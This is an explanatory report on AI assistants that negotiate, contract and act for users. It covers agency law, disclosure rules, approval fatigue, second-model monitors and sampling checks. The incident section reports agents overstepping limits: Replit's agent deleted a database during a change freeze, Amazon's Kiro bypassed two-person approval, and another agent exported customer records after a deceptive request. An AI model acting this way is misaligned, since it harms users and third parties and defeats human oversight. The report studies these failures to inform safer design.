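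Two personal assistants could use the same procedure, but they would need a third party that both trusted. The method also works only if the price is final. If the plumber's assistant can renegotiate after learning that water is coming through the ceiling, the user would have been better off not disclosing the leak.

### How people compare

Most participants in Project Deal wanted to do it again, and 46% would pay for such a service. The average participant gave an interview of under ten minutes and got about five deals, counting both purchases and sales. Anthropic gives no figure for the time this saved. For someone who values her time at $30 an hour, the $2.45 that a Haiku buyer lost per item is worth about five minutes. Haggling over a second-hand lamp by hand could easily take longer, so a weak assistant may still be worth using for cheap items. On a $25,000 car, paying 2% too much costs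 $500, which is enough to justify spending an evening haggling by hand.

People are not especially good at bargaining either. In one out of five agreements, the two sides wanted the same thing on some issue but failed to agree on it, according to an analysis of 32 studies cited by Yang and Nyarko.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had players trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Groups of people and groups of language models ended up with similar total gains. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed what they considered fair and were refused more often. A model's generosity does little harm among other generous models, since what one gives away another receives, but a user whose assistant bargains with a tougher opponent won't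 recover what the assistant gives away.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of research on negotiation, cites a study of supply contracts in which models were more likely than people to reach a deal. That could make trade more efficient but also increase inequality.

Users may not choose the arrangement that earns them the most. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisers that suggest moves with delegates that negotiate by themselves. According to Yang and Nyarko, the 200-plus participants got better results from the delegate but preferred the adviser, which left them in control.

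## Who is bound by what an assistant sends

Suppose the user's assistant has agreed to pay the plumber $290 for a visit on Thursday, and the plumber has turned down another job to come. The user reads the thread for the first time when she lands, and would rather wait for a cheaper quote. Whether she can back out depends on contract law, and much of the relevant law predates language models.

### A contract that nobody read

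In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, the two sides' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

According to the Act's official comment, the intention that a contract requires from each side comes from programming and using the machine. One of its examples is a computer that orders goods according to stock levels. The owner chose those levels, so her intention is easy to find. An assistant told to get a leak fixed chooses the tradesman, the day and the price. The user's intention is much vaguer in that case, but section 14 sets no minimum level of detail for it.

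Section 14 removes only one excuse, so a court would still have to decide under ordinary contract law whether a message such as "Thursday should work" accepted an offer.

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its actions, even unexpected ones. An optional article makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected an action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. In that case, the other party can't rely on the action.

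### When a mistake can be undone

Section 10 of the American Act gives people a limited right to withdraw from orders they place by mistake. Suppose a customer orders a tap from a shop's automated agent and types 11 instead of 1. He can cancel the order if the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. Once he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the shop that he didn't intend the order, and return the taps or follow its reasonable instructions for dealing with them. He must also not have used the taps or benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by showing customers a confirmation screen.

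The right to withdraw covers only mistakes that a person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a plumber types $29 instead of $290 and a user's assistant accepts immediately, the plumber may be able to withdraw. If the assistant misreads his $290 as $29, the user has no such right and has to rely on the general law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. An assistant that repeated the terms and asked the plumber to confirm them would give him a chance to correct his error and make the deal more secure for the user.

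### Actual and apparent authority

Under the law of agency, an agent has *actual authority* to do what the person it represents has allowed. It has *apparent authority* if that person's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the distinction between actual and apparent authority to a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The shop cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The chatbot's scripts set its actual authority, but customers can't see them, so the article examines what the shop led customers to believe.

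If the user told her assistant to get the leak fixed for under $300, it had actual authority to accept a $290 offer, even though she never saw it. But Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that permission to buy something may not cover the particular seller, substitute or timing the agent chose.

If the assistant accepted $340, it exceeded its actual authority. The plumber could argue that she let it write from her account and gave him no reason to suspect a limit. That argument is fairly strong for a $340 repair, but much weaker if he asked about a leak and the assistant ordered a $6,000 bathroom. It fails if the assistant had already told him that her limit was $300. Many of the models Liu tested revealed their users' limits, which hurts a user while she is bargaining but could help her later dispute a deal above the limit.

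Apparent authority is hard to apply if the plumber thinks he is writing to the user herself, because he then has no belief about what any agent may do. A court might instead treat the messages as hers.

### Where the comparison fails

When a human agent exceeds his authority and his client is not bound by the contract, the other party can usually claim against the agent. An AI assistant is not a legal person, so the other party can't sue it. That party or the user will bear the loss unless one of them can recover it from the company that made the assistant.

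*Artificial acceptance*, an analysis by the British law firm Cripps, therefore classes an assistant as an instrument of its user. On this view, the user must honour the terms the assistant accepts, even if she hasn't read them, provided that the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them and they comply with the law. The American Act's comment also calls an electronic agent a tool, but the two approaches can give different results, as this simplified table shows.

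| What the assistant accepted | If the law treats it like a human agent | If the law treats it as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| $290, within the user's limit | She owes $290 | She owes $290 |
| $340, when the plumber didn't know the limit | She owes $340 if her conduct gave him reason to trust the assistant | She owes $340 |
| $340, after telling the plumber the limit | She probably owes nothing under the deal | She owes $340, unless the law of mistake or a rule like UNCITRAL's excuses her |

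### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on what an AI system told someone concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline then refused to pay, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

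Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which was "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because it found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, and not because the chatbot had made a contract at the lower fare. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. An airline that invites the public to consult its chatbot plainly owes its customers some care. It is less clear what a private seller owes a stranger, for example when the seller's assistant says he is at home but he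 is out, as happened in the Muse keyboard sale. The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), under March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

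### Rulings on consumers' own assistants

The most important recent case about a consumer's assistant is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon through users' password-protected accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

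The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court did not consider Perplexity to be accessing Amazon's computers through the assistant, under the federal law against computer intrusion. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum* quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and interprets the ruling as making the user responsible for the assistant's actions.

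The ruling does not establish that a shopper must pay for whatever her assistant orders. It was preliminary and concerned computer access, and the court left room for claims under contract and tort law (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

Some companies are trying to settle who is bound through their terms. Since March 2026, Target has treated orders by its AI shopping assistant as authorised by the customer even when the assistant makes a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users, for example by finding them unconscionable (grossly unfair).

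### Who can cancel a promise

Once an assistant has made a promise, it has to keep track of whether the promise still holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants know who has the right to cancel a promise, which the paper calls *standing*. The person who received the promise has standing, as does anyone whom that person or the assistant's operator authorises. Being a manager does not by itself give someone standing.

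In their simulated workplace chat, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and it promises to. The assistant later gets a cancellation from Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Some cancel directly, while others only hint, pass on a second-hand report, or claim that the room is closed. In one version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. The researchers also varied how long the assistant had to wait and whether its instructions said who could cancel. With eight kinds of task, this made 1,440 episodes, of which they used 1,080 for the results.

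Without such instructions, smaller models often carried out promises that Alice had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after she cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged her message, then booked the room a few turns later. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never made this mistake, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague without standing told them to. When a colleague reversed Alice's cancellation, five of the six models obeyed in at least two-thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed in 8%.

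The models forgot some of the promises they dropped. They failed to keep between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one task left out text that the assistant needed.

The researchers then gave the models more information to see which error this fixed. A sentence saying that only Alice or someone she named could release the promise reduced Qwen3.8-27B's rate of wrongly dropping promises from 64% to 37%, counting both direct cancellations and hints. A note saying who was owed the promise reduced the rate to 10%. Neither addition reliably stopped the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, as the next table shows.

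| Information the assistant had | Cancelled promises carried out by Qwen3.5-9B | By Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 67% | 53% |
| The rule about who can cancel | 72% | 46% |
| A note of whom the promise is owed to | 63% | 74% |
| The same note, updated after a valid cancellation | 24% | 32% |
| A ledger of promises that the assistant keeps itself | 6% | 4% |

The plain note made Gemma worse because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled. The ledger worked much better, but without a rule about who could cancel, the models recorded 42–85% of invalid cancellations as valid and dropped more promises they should have kept. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the ledger and the rule, and 49% with the rule alone. The other four models tested this way improved by four to ten percentage points, which could be chance.

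The experiment used scripted chats and didn't test what happens when an assistant takes orders from one person and makes promises to outsiders, as personal assistants usually do. If the assistant has promised a plumber that the user will be in on Thursday, the user can tell it to cancel, but only the plumber can release her from the promise. An assistant that treats her instruction as a release might not warn her that the plumber could charge for the cancelled visit.

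### What the other party is owed

A plumber who knows that a program is writing to him can ask whether the user has seen the price. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires *providers*, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, to design those systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The requirement also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Because the duty falls on the provider, someone who uses an assistant to sell a bicycle doesn't have to add a notice herself.

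Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that amendments in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start putting machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They had no extra time to meet the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

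The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that assistants that book, buy or handle correspondence should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. One example is an email with an AI label at the top. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a hidden mark like the one email programs use for automatic replies. The guidelines are not binding. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that the AI Act never uses the word "agent".

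The duty has several exceptions. It doesn't apply when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, though the Commission limits this to cases where almost no doubt remains. It also doesn't cover traditional out-of-office replies, messages between assistants that aren't meant to reach a person, or drafts that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Nor does it cover spam filters, because they don't converse with anyone. An assistant that silently archives the plumber's offer would probably not have to tell him, even though he may lose more from the missed offer than from an unlabelled reply.

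Article 50 doesn't require a way to reach the user. Knowing her name doesn't help the plumber much if every message he sends her goes to the assistant. If he has mistyped his price and wants to withdraw under section 10, he has to notify her promptly, but her assistant may archive the notice. The assistant could avoid this by giving anyone it makes a deal with a phone number, or a reply link that always reaches her. The link should work only for people who already have a deal with her, because advertisers would abuse an open one.

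### The case against labelling every message

People stop noticing a warning they see all the time. In its guidelines, the Commission calls this "banner blindness" and says one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. It also expects reminders in riskier situations, such as financial advice, and disclosure whenever someone asks or seems confused.

Labeling every message also doesn't show which ones matter. If every message about a sale has the same label, the buyer can't tell which few to check with the seller.

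Disclosure can also hurt the user. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes online platforms that block AI agents or give them worse service, often in secret. An assistant that identifies itself may therefore do worse than one that passes for its user. Pattison and colleagues still want agents to say whom they act for, but they would also require platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms.

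These are good reasons not to repeat the label, but weak reasons to leave it out altogether. One notice at the start would have told the keyboard's buyer that the seller might not know he was coming. When the assistant is about to agree to something, a more specific notice would help, such as "She hasn't seen this price yet." That notice would also affect the plumber's legal position, because he could no longer reasonably assume she had approved the price. He might then wait for her answer before turning down another job.

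## When an assistant should ask first

The assistant could have asked the user before it accepted the plumber's $290. Asking would have helped only if she had received the request in time and read it properly. Requests also interrupt her, and an assistant that asks about everything saves her little work.

### What a question is worth

Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the chance that the user would catch the error if asked, and c the cost of interrupting her. Asking prevents an average loss of q × L × d, so it is worthwhile when

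q × L × d > c.

Suppose the assistant is about to accept an appointment for a user. There is a 1% chance that this is a mistake, which would waste 200 minutes of her time, and a request for approval takes her half a minute. If she always catches errors, asking saves two minutes on average, four times as long as the request takes. If she catches only one in five, asking saves 0.4 minutes, less than the request takes, so it isn't worth the interruption. Asking breaks even when she catches a quarter of the errors.

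The next table applies the formula to other actions, again with invented figures and a cost of half a minute.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 5% | 1 minute | Asking never pays |
| Tell a friend that Thursday suits her | 2% | 20 minutes | Asking never pays |
| Accept an appointment | 1% | 200 minutes | 25% |
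| Accept a $290 quote | 5% | 300 minutes | 3.3% |
| Give a stranger her address | 5% | 1,000 minutes | 1% |

Asking about the address makes sense even if she barely pays attention, but having her approve newsletters would waste her time even if she were a perfect reviewer.

The formula leaves out the harm done when she refuses an action that was right. If she refuses such actions with probability f, and each refusal does harm W, asking has to save more than c + (1 − q) × f × W. The formula also assumes that she can answer in time. If she is still on her flight at the plumber's six o'clock deadline, waiting for her answer loses the slot. The assistant would do better to tell him that she can confirm this evening and ask whether he can hold the slot, since this doesn't commit her to anything.

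### Why people stop reading requests

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

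A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Measuring d requires planting an error and seeing who catches it. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

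Part of the reason is that approving without reading usually works. If 99 requests in 100 are fine, a user who approves them all is right 99% of the time and finishes sooner, and she may never learn about the one mistake. A needless request therefore takes half a minute and also makes her less likely to catch the next real error. At the testers' early rate, a half-minute request is worthwhile only if the expected loss, q × L, is above 2.9 minutes. After 50 requests, that threshold rises to ten minutes.

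People may catch more errors in an email assistant's requests than the testers did, because the testers were not working on their own projects and shell commands are harder to read than "Accept $290 for Thursday?" Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement of its own. But Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse*, expects Muse's users to click through requests too, since they use it to avoid this sort of busywork.

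Some users turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code in a mode that skips approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it.

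More detailed requests help people reject unsafe actions, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about a simulated agent's requests. With an ordinary short request, they approved 55% of the unsafe actions and took a median of 16 seconds. A fuller version repeated the user's original instruction, showed the exact action and stated its combined effect with earlier steps. People who saw this version approved 24% of the unsafe actions and took 33 seconds.

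In the formula, d rose from 45% to 76% while c doubled. For an action with an expected loss of two minutes, the net benefit of asking would rise from about 0.6 minutes to just under one. But people also refused 14% of harmless actions with the fuller version, up from 8%. If each wrong refusal wastes five minutes of the user's time, the extra refusals cancel most of the improvement. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. A user who sees one bad request in a hundred would probably catch a smaller share of them.

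*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the damage goes beyond fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". It draws on the *irony of automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a machine does more of the work, people lose the skills they need to take over from it. A user who hasn't arranged her own appointments for a year may no longer know what a plumber normally charges, so she would miss an inflated quote even if she read the request carefully.

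Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an assistant on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the assistant may learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. They argue that this risk exists in a position paper, but do not measure it. Some of their proposed remedies, such as rotating reviewers and working in shifts, suit a company better than one person with an inbox. Others would work for both, including grouping related actions into one request and planting known errors to test whether the reviewer is still reading.

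### Asking too little and asking too much

Users complain more about assistants that fail to ask. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent did a job in a way its user hadn't expected. With a language model's help, they found 6,623 such reports and sorted them into 23 categories, a taxonomy they call MANDATE.

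Agents took consequential actions without asking in 276 reports (4.2%) and asked when they should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%). In a typical case of asking too little, a user wanted small changes to a program, and the agent made them and published them to a shared copy before he had reviewed them. In a typical case of asking too much, an agent with permission to edit files kept outlining its plan and waiting for the user to press "continue".

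The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts, with 14 to 17 people rating each category of failure. The users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale. They rated failing to ask as more serious and harder to notice than average. When an assistant fails to ask, the user sees no sign of it, just as with an archived message. Across all 23 categories, the failures users considered most serious also tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61).

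These results don't mean that assistants should ask more often. People who post on Reddit pick memorable failures, and how often a category appeared there was almost unrelated to how many of the 73 users had experienced it. Most of the posts were about programming. The low rating for needless questions probably reflects the annoyance they cause at the time, and may not include their effect on how carefully people read later requests.

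### What 695 incidents show about approval

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures serious enough to reach the news. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and found 979 candidates by searching for agent products, tags and titles. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against news reports, they had 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it.

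Twelve categories of failure were developed from the incidents, and an incident could belong to several. Each agent's level of autonomy was also recorded. It was low in 453 incidents, meaning that the user took part in each step. In the other 242 it was high, so the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
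| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users couldn't easily pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| It went beyond the task | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
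| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Its behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 |
| It extended old permissions to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| The user came to depend on it | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, an assistant might go beyond the task by altering a photograph in a way the user hadn't requested. In one high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

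Wang and colleagues conclude that adding an approval step is not enough, because the step can fail in several ways. The agent may ignore it, as Replit's programming agent did when it deleted a company's database during an explicit freeze on changes. The step may be missing where it is needed, as when a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request and nobody had to approve the export. An agent may also inherit a person's authority. Amazon's Kiro agent took on an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and caused a 13-hour outage of a cloud service in mainland China. Or the approver may stop reading the requests. Only this last problem lowers d. In the other cases nobody gets a request, so better wording would not help.

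The incidents can't show how often approval works, because when a user reads a request and refuses it, there is no incident for journalists to report. The databases also don't record whether an approval step existed or how many actions the agent took after the last human input. Comparing the two levels reveals little about approval either, because an agent counts as highly autonomous whether its user approved its plan or only saw a summary afterwards.

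The databases over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. The highly autonomous cases are also mostly recent, so some differences between the columns may come from newer products. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

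### Approving everything

The simplest design asks before every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this design with two alternatives for a personal assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

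| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves everything | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Requiring approval for every action blocked the most, although its lead over the model could be due to chance. Each request took about eight seconds, compared with half a minute in the example, but the participants were already watching the assistant, had nothing else to do, and judged only 18 actions. This design works best in those conditions, when the assistant is new and there are few decisions. A user whose assistant takes 40 actions a day would, by the second afternoon, have reviewed as many requests as the testers who were catching one dangerous command in 20.

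The blocking rates probably understate how many real errors people would catch, because participants may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

An assistant can also ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that do this. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people read plans more closely. Some of the rejections may have been requests for a different approach, though. For the plumber, the user could approve "any time on Thursday, up to $300, and he can have the address" before the assistants exchange their six messages.

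Once a plan is agreed, the assistant has to keep to it. Departures from the expected way of doing a job, including from agreed plans, made up 11.5% of the reports that Mittal and colleagues collected. Asking the user to confirm partway through could catch some of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

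### Asking by stakes and reversibility

If an assistant takes 40 actions a day and only two of them could do serious harm, it could ask the user about those two alone. At half a minute per request, she would spend one minute a day on requests instead of 20, and she would have a reason to read them. This design follows from the formula, and it works best when most actions are trivial and the dangerous ones are easy to recognise.

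Claude Code reads files without asking, because reading changes nothing. It also edits files in the current project without asking, where developers can restore an earlier version. Actions with more potential for harm go through a further check.

Email is harder to sort. All the messages in Robb's keyboard sale were Marketplace replies, but only some could do harm, so the assistant has to consider whether a reply names a price, promises a time or reveals something private. If it misunderstands a message, it may also underestimate the stakes. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse than they seem. The user can restore an archived message with one click, but only if she knows it is there, and if it came from a plumber, he may have taken another job by then.

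Some losses fall on people other than the user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed, and then couldn't put the person back. If L counts only the user's losses, the assistant will ask too rarely before actions like this.

Letting users decide which actions need their approval doesn't necessarily help. The people who wrote rules in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. When it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Yan did not establish why. People may feel safer once they have set rules,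 and those who had chosen "never" no longer saw the requests they would have refused.

After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests for approval make clear whether an action can be undone. They also want users to be able to say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. If the user only rejects the plumber's $290 price, the assistant can't tell whether she wants a lower price or a different plumber.

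### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic introduced *auto mode* to address approval fatigue. In this mode, a second model approves or blocks the riskier actions in the user's place. Meta's Sentinel also checks actions separately, but relies on permissions the user has already given. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published tests all concern programming.

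The model's main advantage is its consistency. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands regardless of how long the session lasted. The testers caught only six commands that the model had allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to just under 90%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people choose their own mode and may do different work in each.

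The model checks actions in two passes. Anthropic found that a quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both passes could be from about 9% to 30%.

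In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Muse gave a similar explanation for sharing Robb's address. A second model can judge how dangerous an action is from the action itself, but there may be no record of what the user wants.

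The second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, to keep the agent from persuading it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so hidden instructions in an email can't influence it directly. But it also couldn't check whether the plumber had offered $290 or the assistant had misread his message.

When the model blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

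Yan's study tested a mixed version, in which the model could approve an action or refer it to the user but couldn't block it. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions the user needed.

### Earning permission

Approval can also depend on the assistant's record. Reynar (2026), in *AI should earn the right to hit send*, proposes that people approve every reply at first, then hand over the kinds that the assistant keeps getting right. In his example, a customer asks for the price of licences for 15 people. Finding the price and drafting the reply are safe because someone can check them, so only sending the reply is risky. Nylas, which sells email software, describes a similar progression from reviewing every message of a certain kind to reviewing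 only sensitive ones, or none.

This suits frequent, repetitive replies with a clear right answer, such as price quotes. It also avoids the problem with "Allow Always", which Robb had to choose before seeing how Muse would use it. But archiving messages in a personal inbox is also risky. If an assistant archives the plumber's offer, it never drafts a reply, so the mistake doesn't count against its record.

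A convincing record of correct replies takes a long time to build. After 20 correct replies in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 correct replies in a row, or two months at five a day. Few users get that many messages of one kind, and the record could stop being reliable evidence after an update to the model.

Approval fatigue also makes an assistant's record look better than it is. Suppose 5% of its drafts are wrong. If the user catches every error, the assistant has a 36% chance of getting through 20 drafts without a rejection. If she catches only one error in five, the chance is 82%. A tired user would therefore probably give permission to an assistant that a careful user would still be correcting. This is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

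An assistant could count an approval only if the user had the draft open long enough to read it. It could also include an occasional draft with a deliberate mistake and ignore her approvals if she missed it, though it would need a safeguard against sending those drafts. Permission to send without review could also lapse whenever a reply differed from those she had approved, for example by quoting a much higher price. Each of these measures makes her do more of the reviewing that she wanted to hand over.

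## Checking discarded messages and limiting the damage

Requests for approval don't help if the assistant has mistaken the plumber's message for a sales pitch, because it won't ask about a message it has classified that way. Someone can find the mistake only by looking through the discarded messages. Checking all of them would require the user in the running example to read about 93 messages a day, which is the work she uses the assistant to avoid, but she can read a sample instead.

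### The elusion test

Lawyers already check discarded documents this way. In a large lawsuit, each side may have millions of documents, and software or a keyword search picks out the ones that seem relevant. To estimate what the search missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents it set aside. They call this an *elusion test*. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* explains that the elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. In the case it discusses, the court found the test reasonable, and any relevant documents in the sample were to go to the other side.

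The assistant in the running example discards 93 messages a day, 0.1 of them wrongly, so its true elusion rate is about 0.11%. The user doesn't know this. Suppose she reads 300 random discards and finds no mistakes. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The *rule of three* is a shortcut to the same answer. It says that after n checks without a miss, the rate is probably below 3/n.

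The table assumes that she discards 34,000 messages a year and takes ten seconds to judge each one she checks.

| Discards checked, with no miss found | Time | Miss rate is probably below | Misses a year this still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 minutes | 1% | 340 |
| 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.3% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.1% | 34 |

A miss rate of 1% would mean 340 misses a year, almost a fifth of the messages that matter to her. The assistant in the example would probably fail the largest test. Its true miss rate is slightly above 0.1%, so it would get through 3,000 checks without a miss only 4% of the time.

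Checking the small sample is still worth 50 minutes. If an assistant misses one important message a day, 300 checks would find no misses only 4% of the time, compared with 72% if it misses one every ten days.

If she does find misses, the estimate is still rough. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents among 1,078 discards. The true rate could then be from 0.06% to 0.81%. In her inbox, that would be 20 to 275 misses a year.

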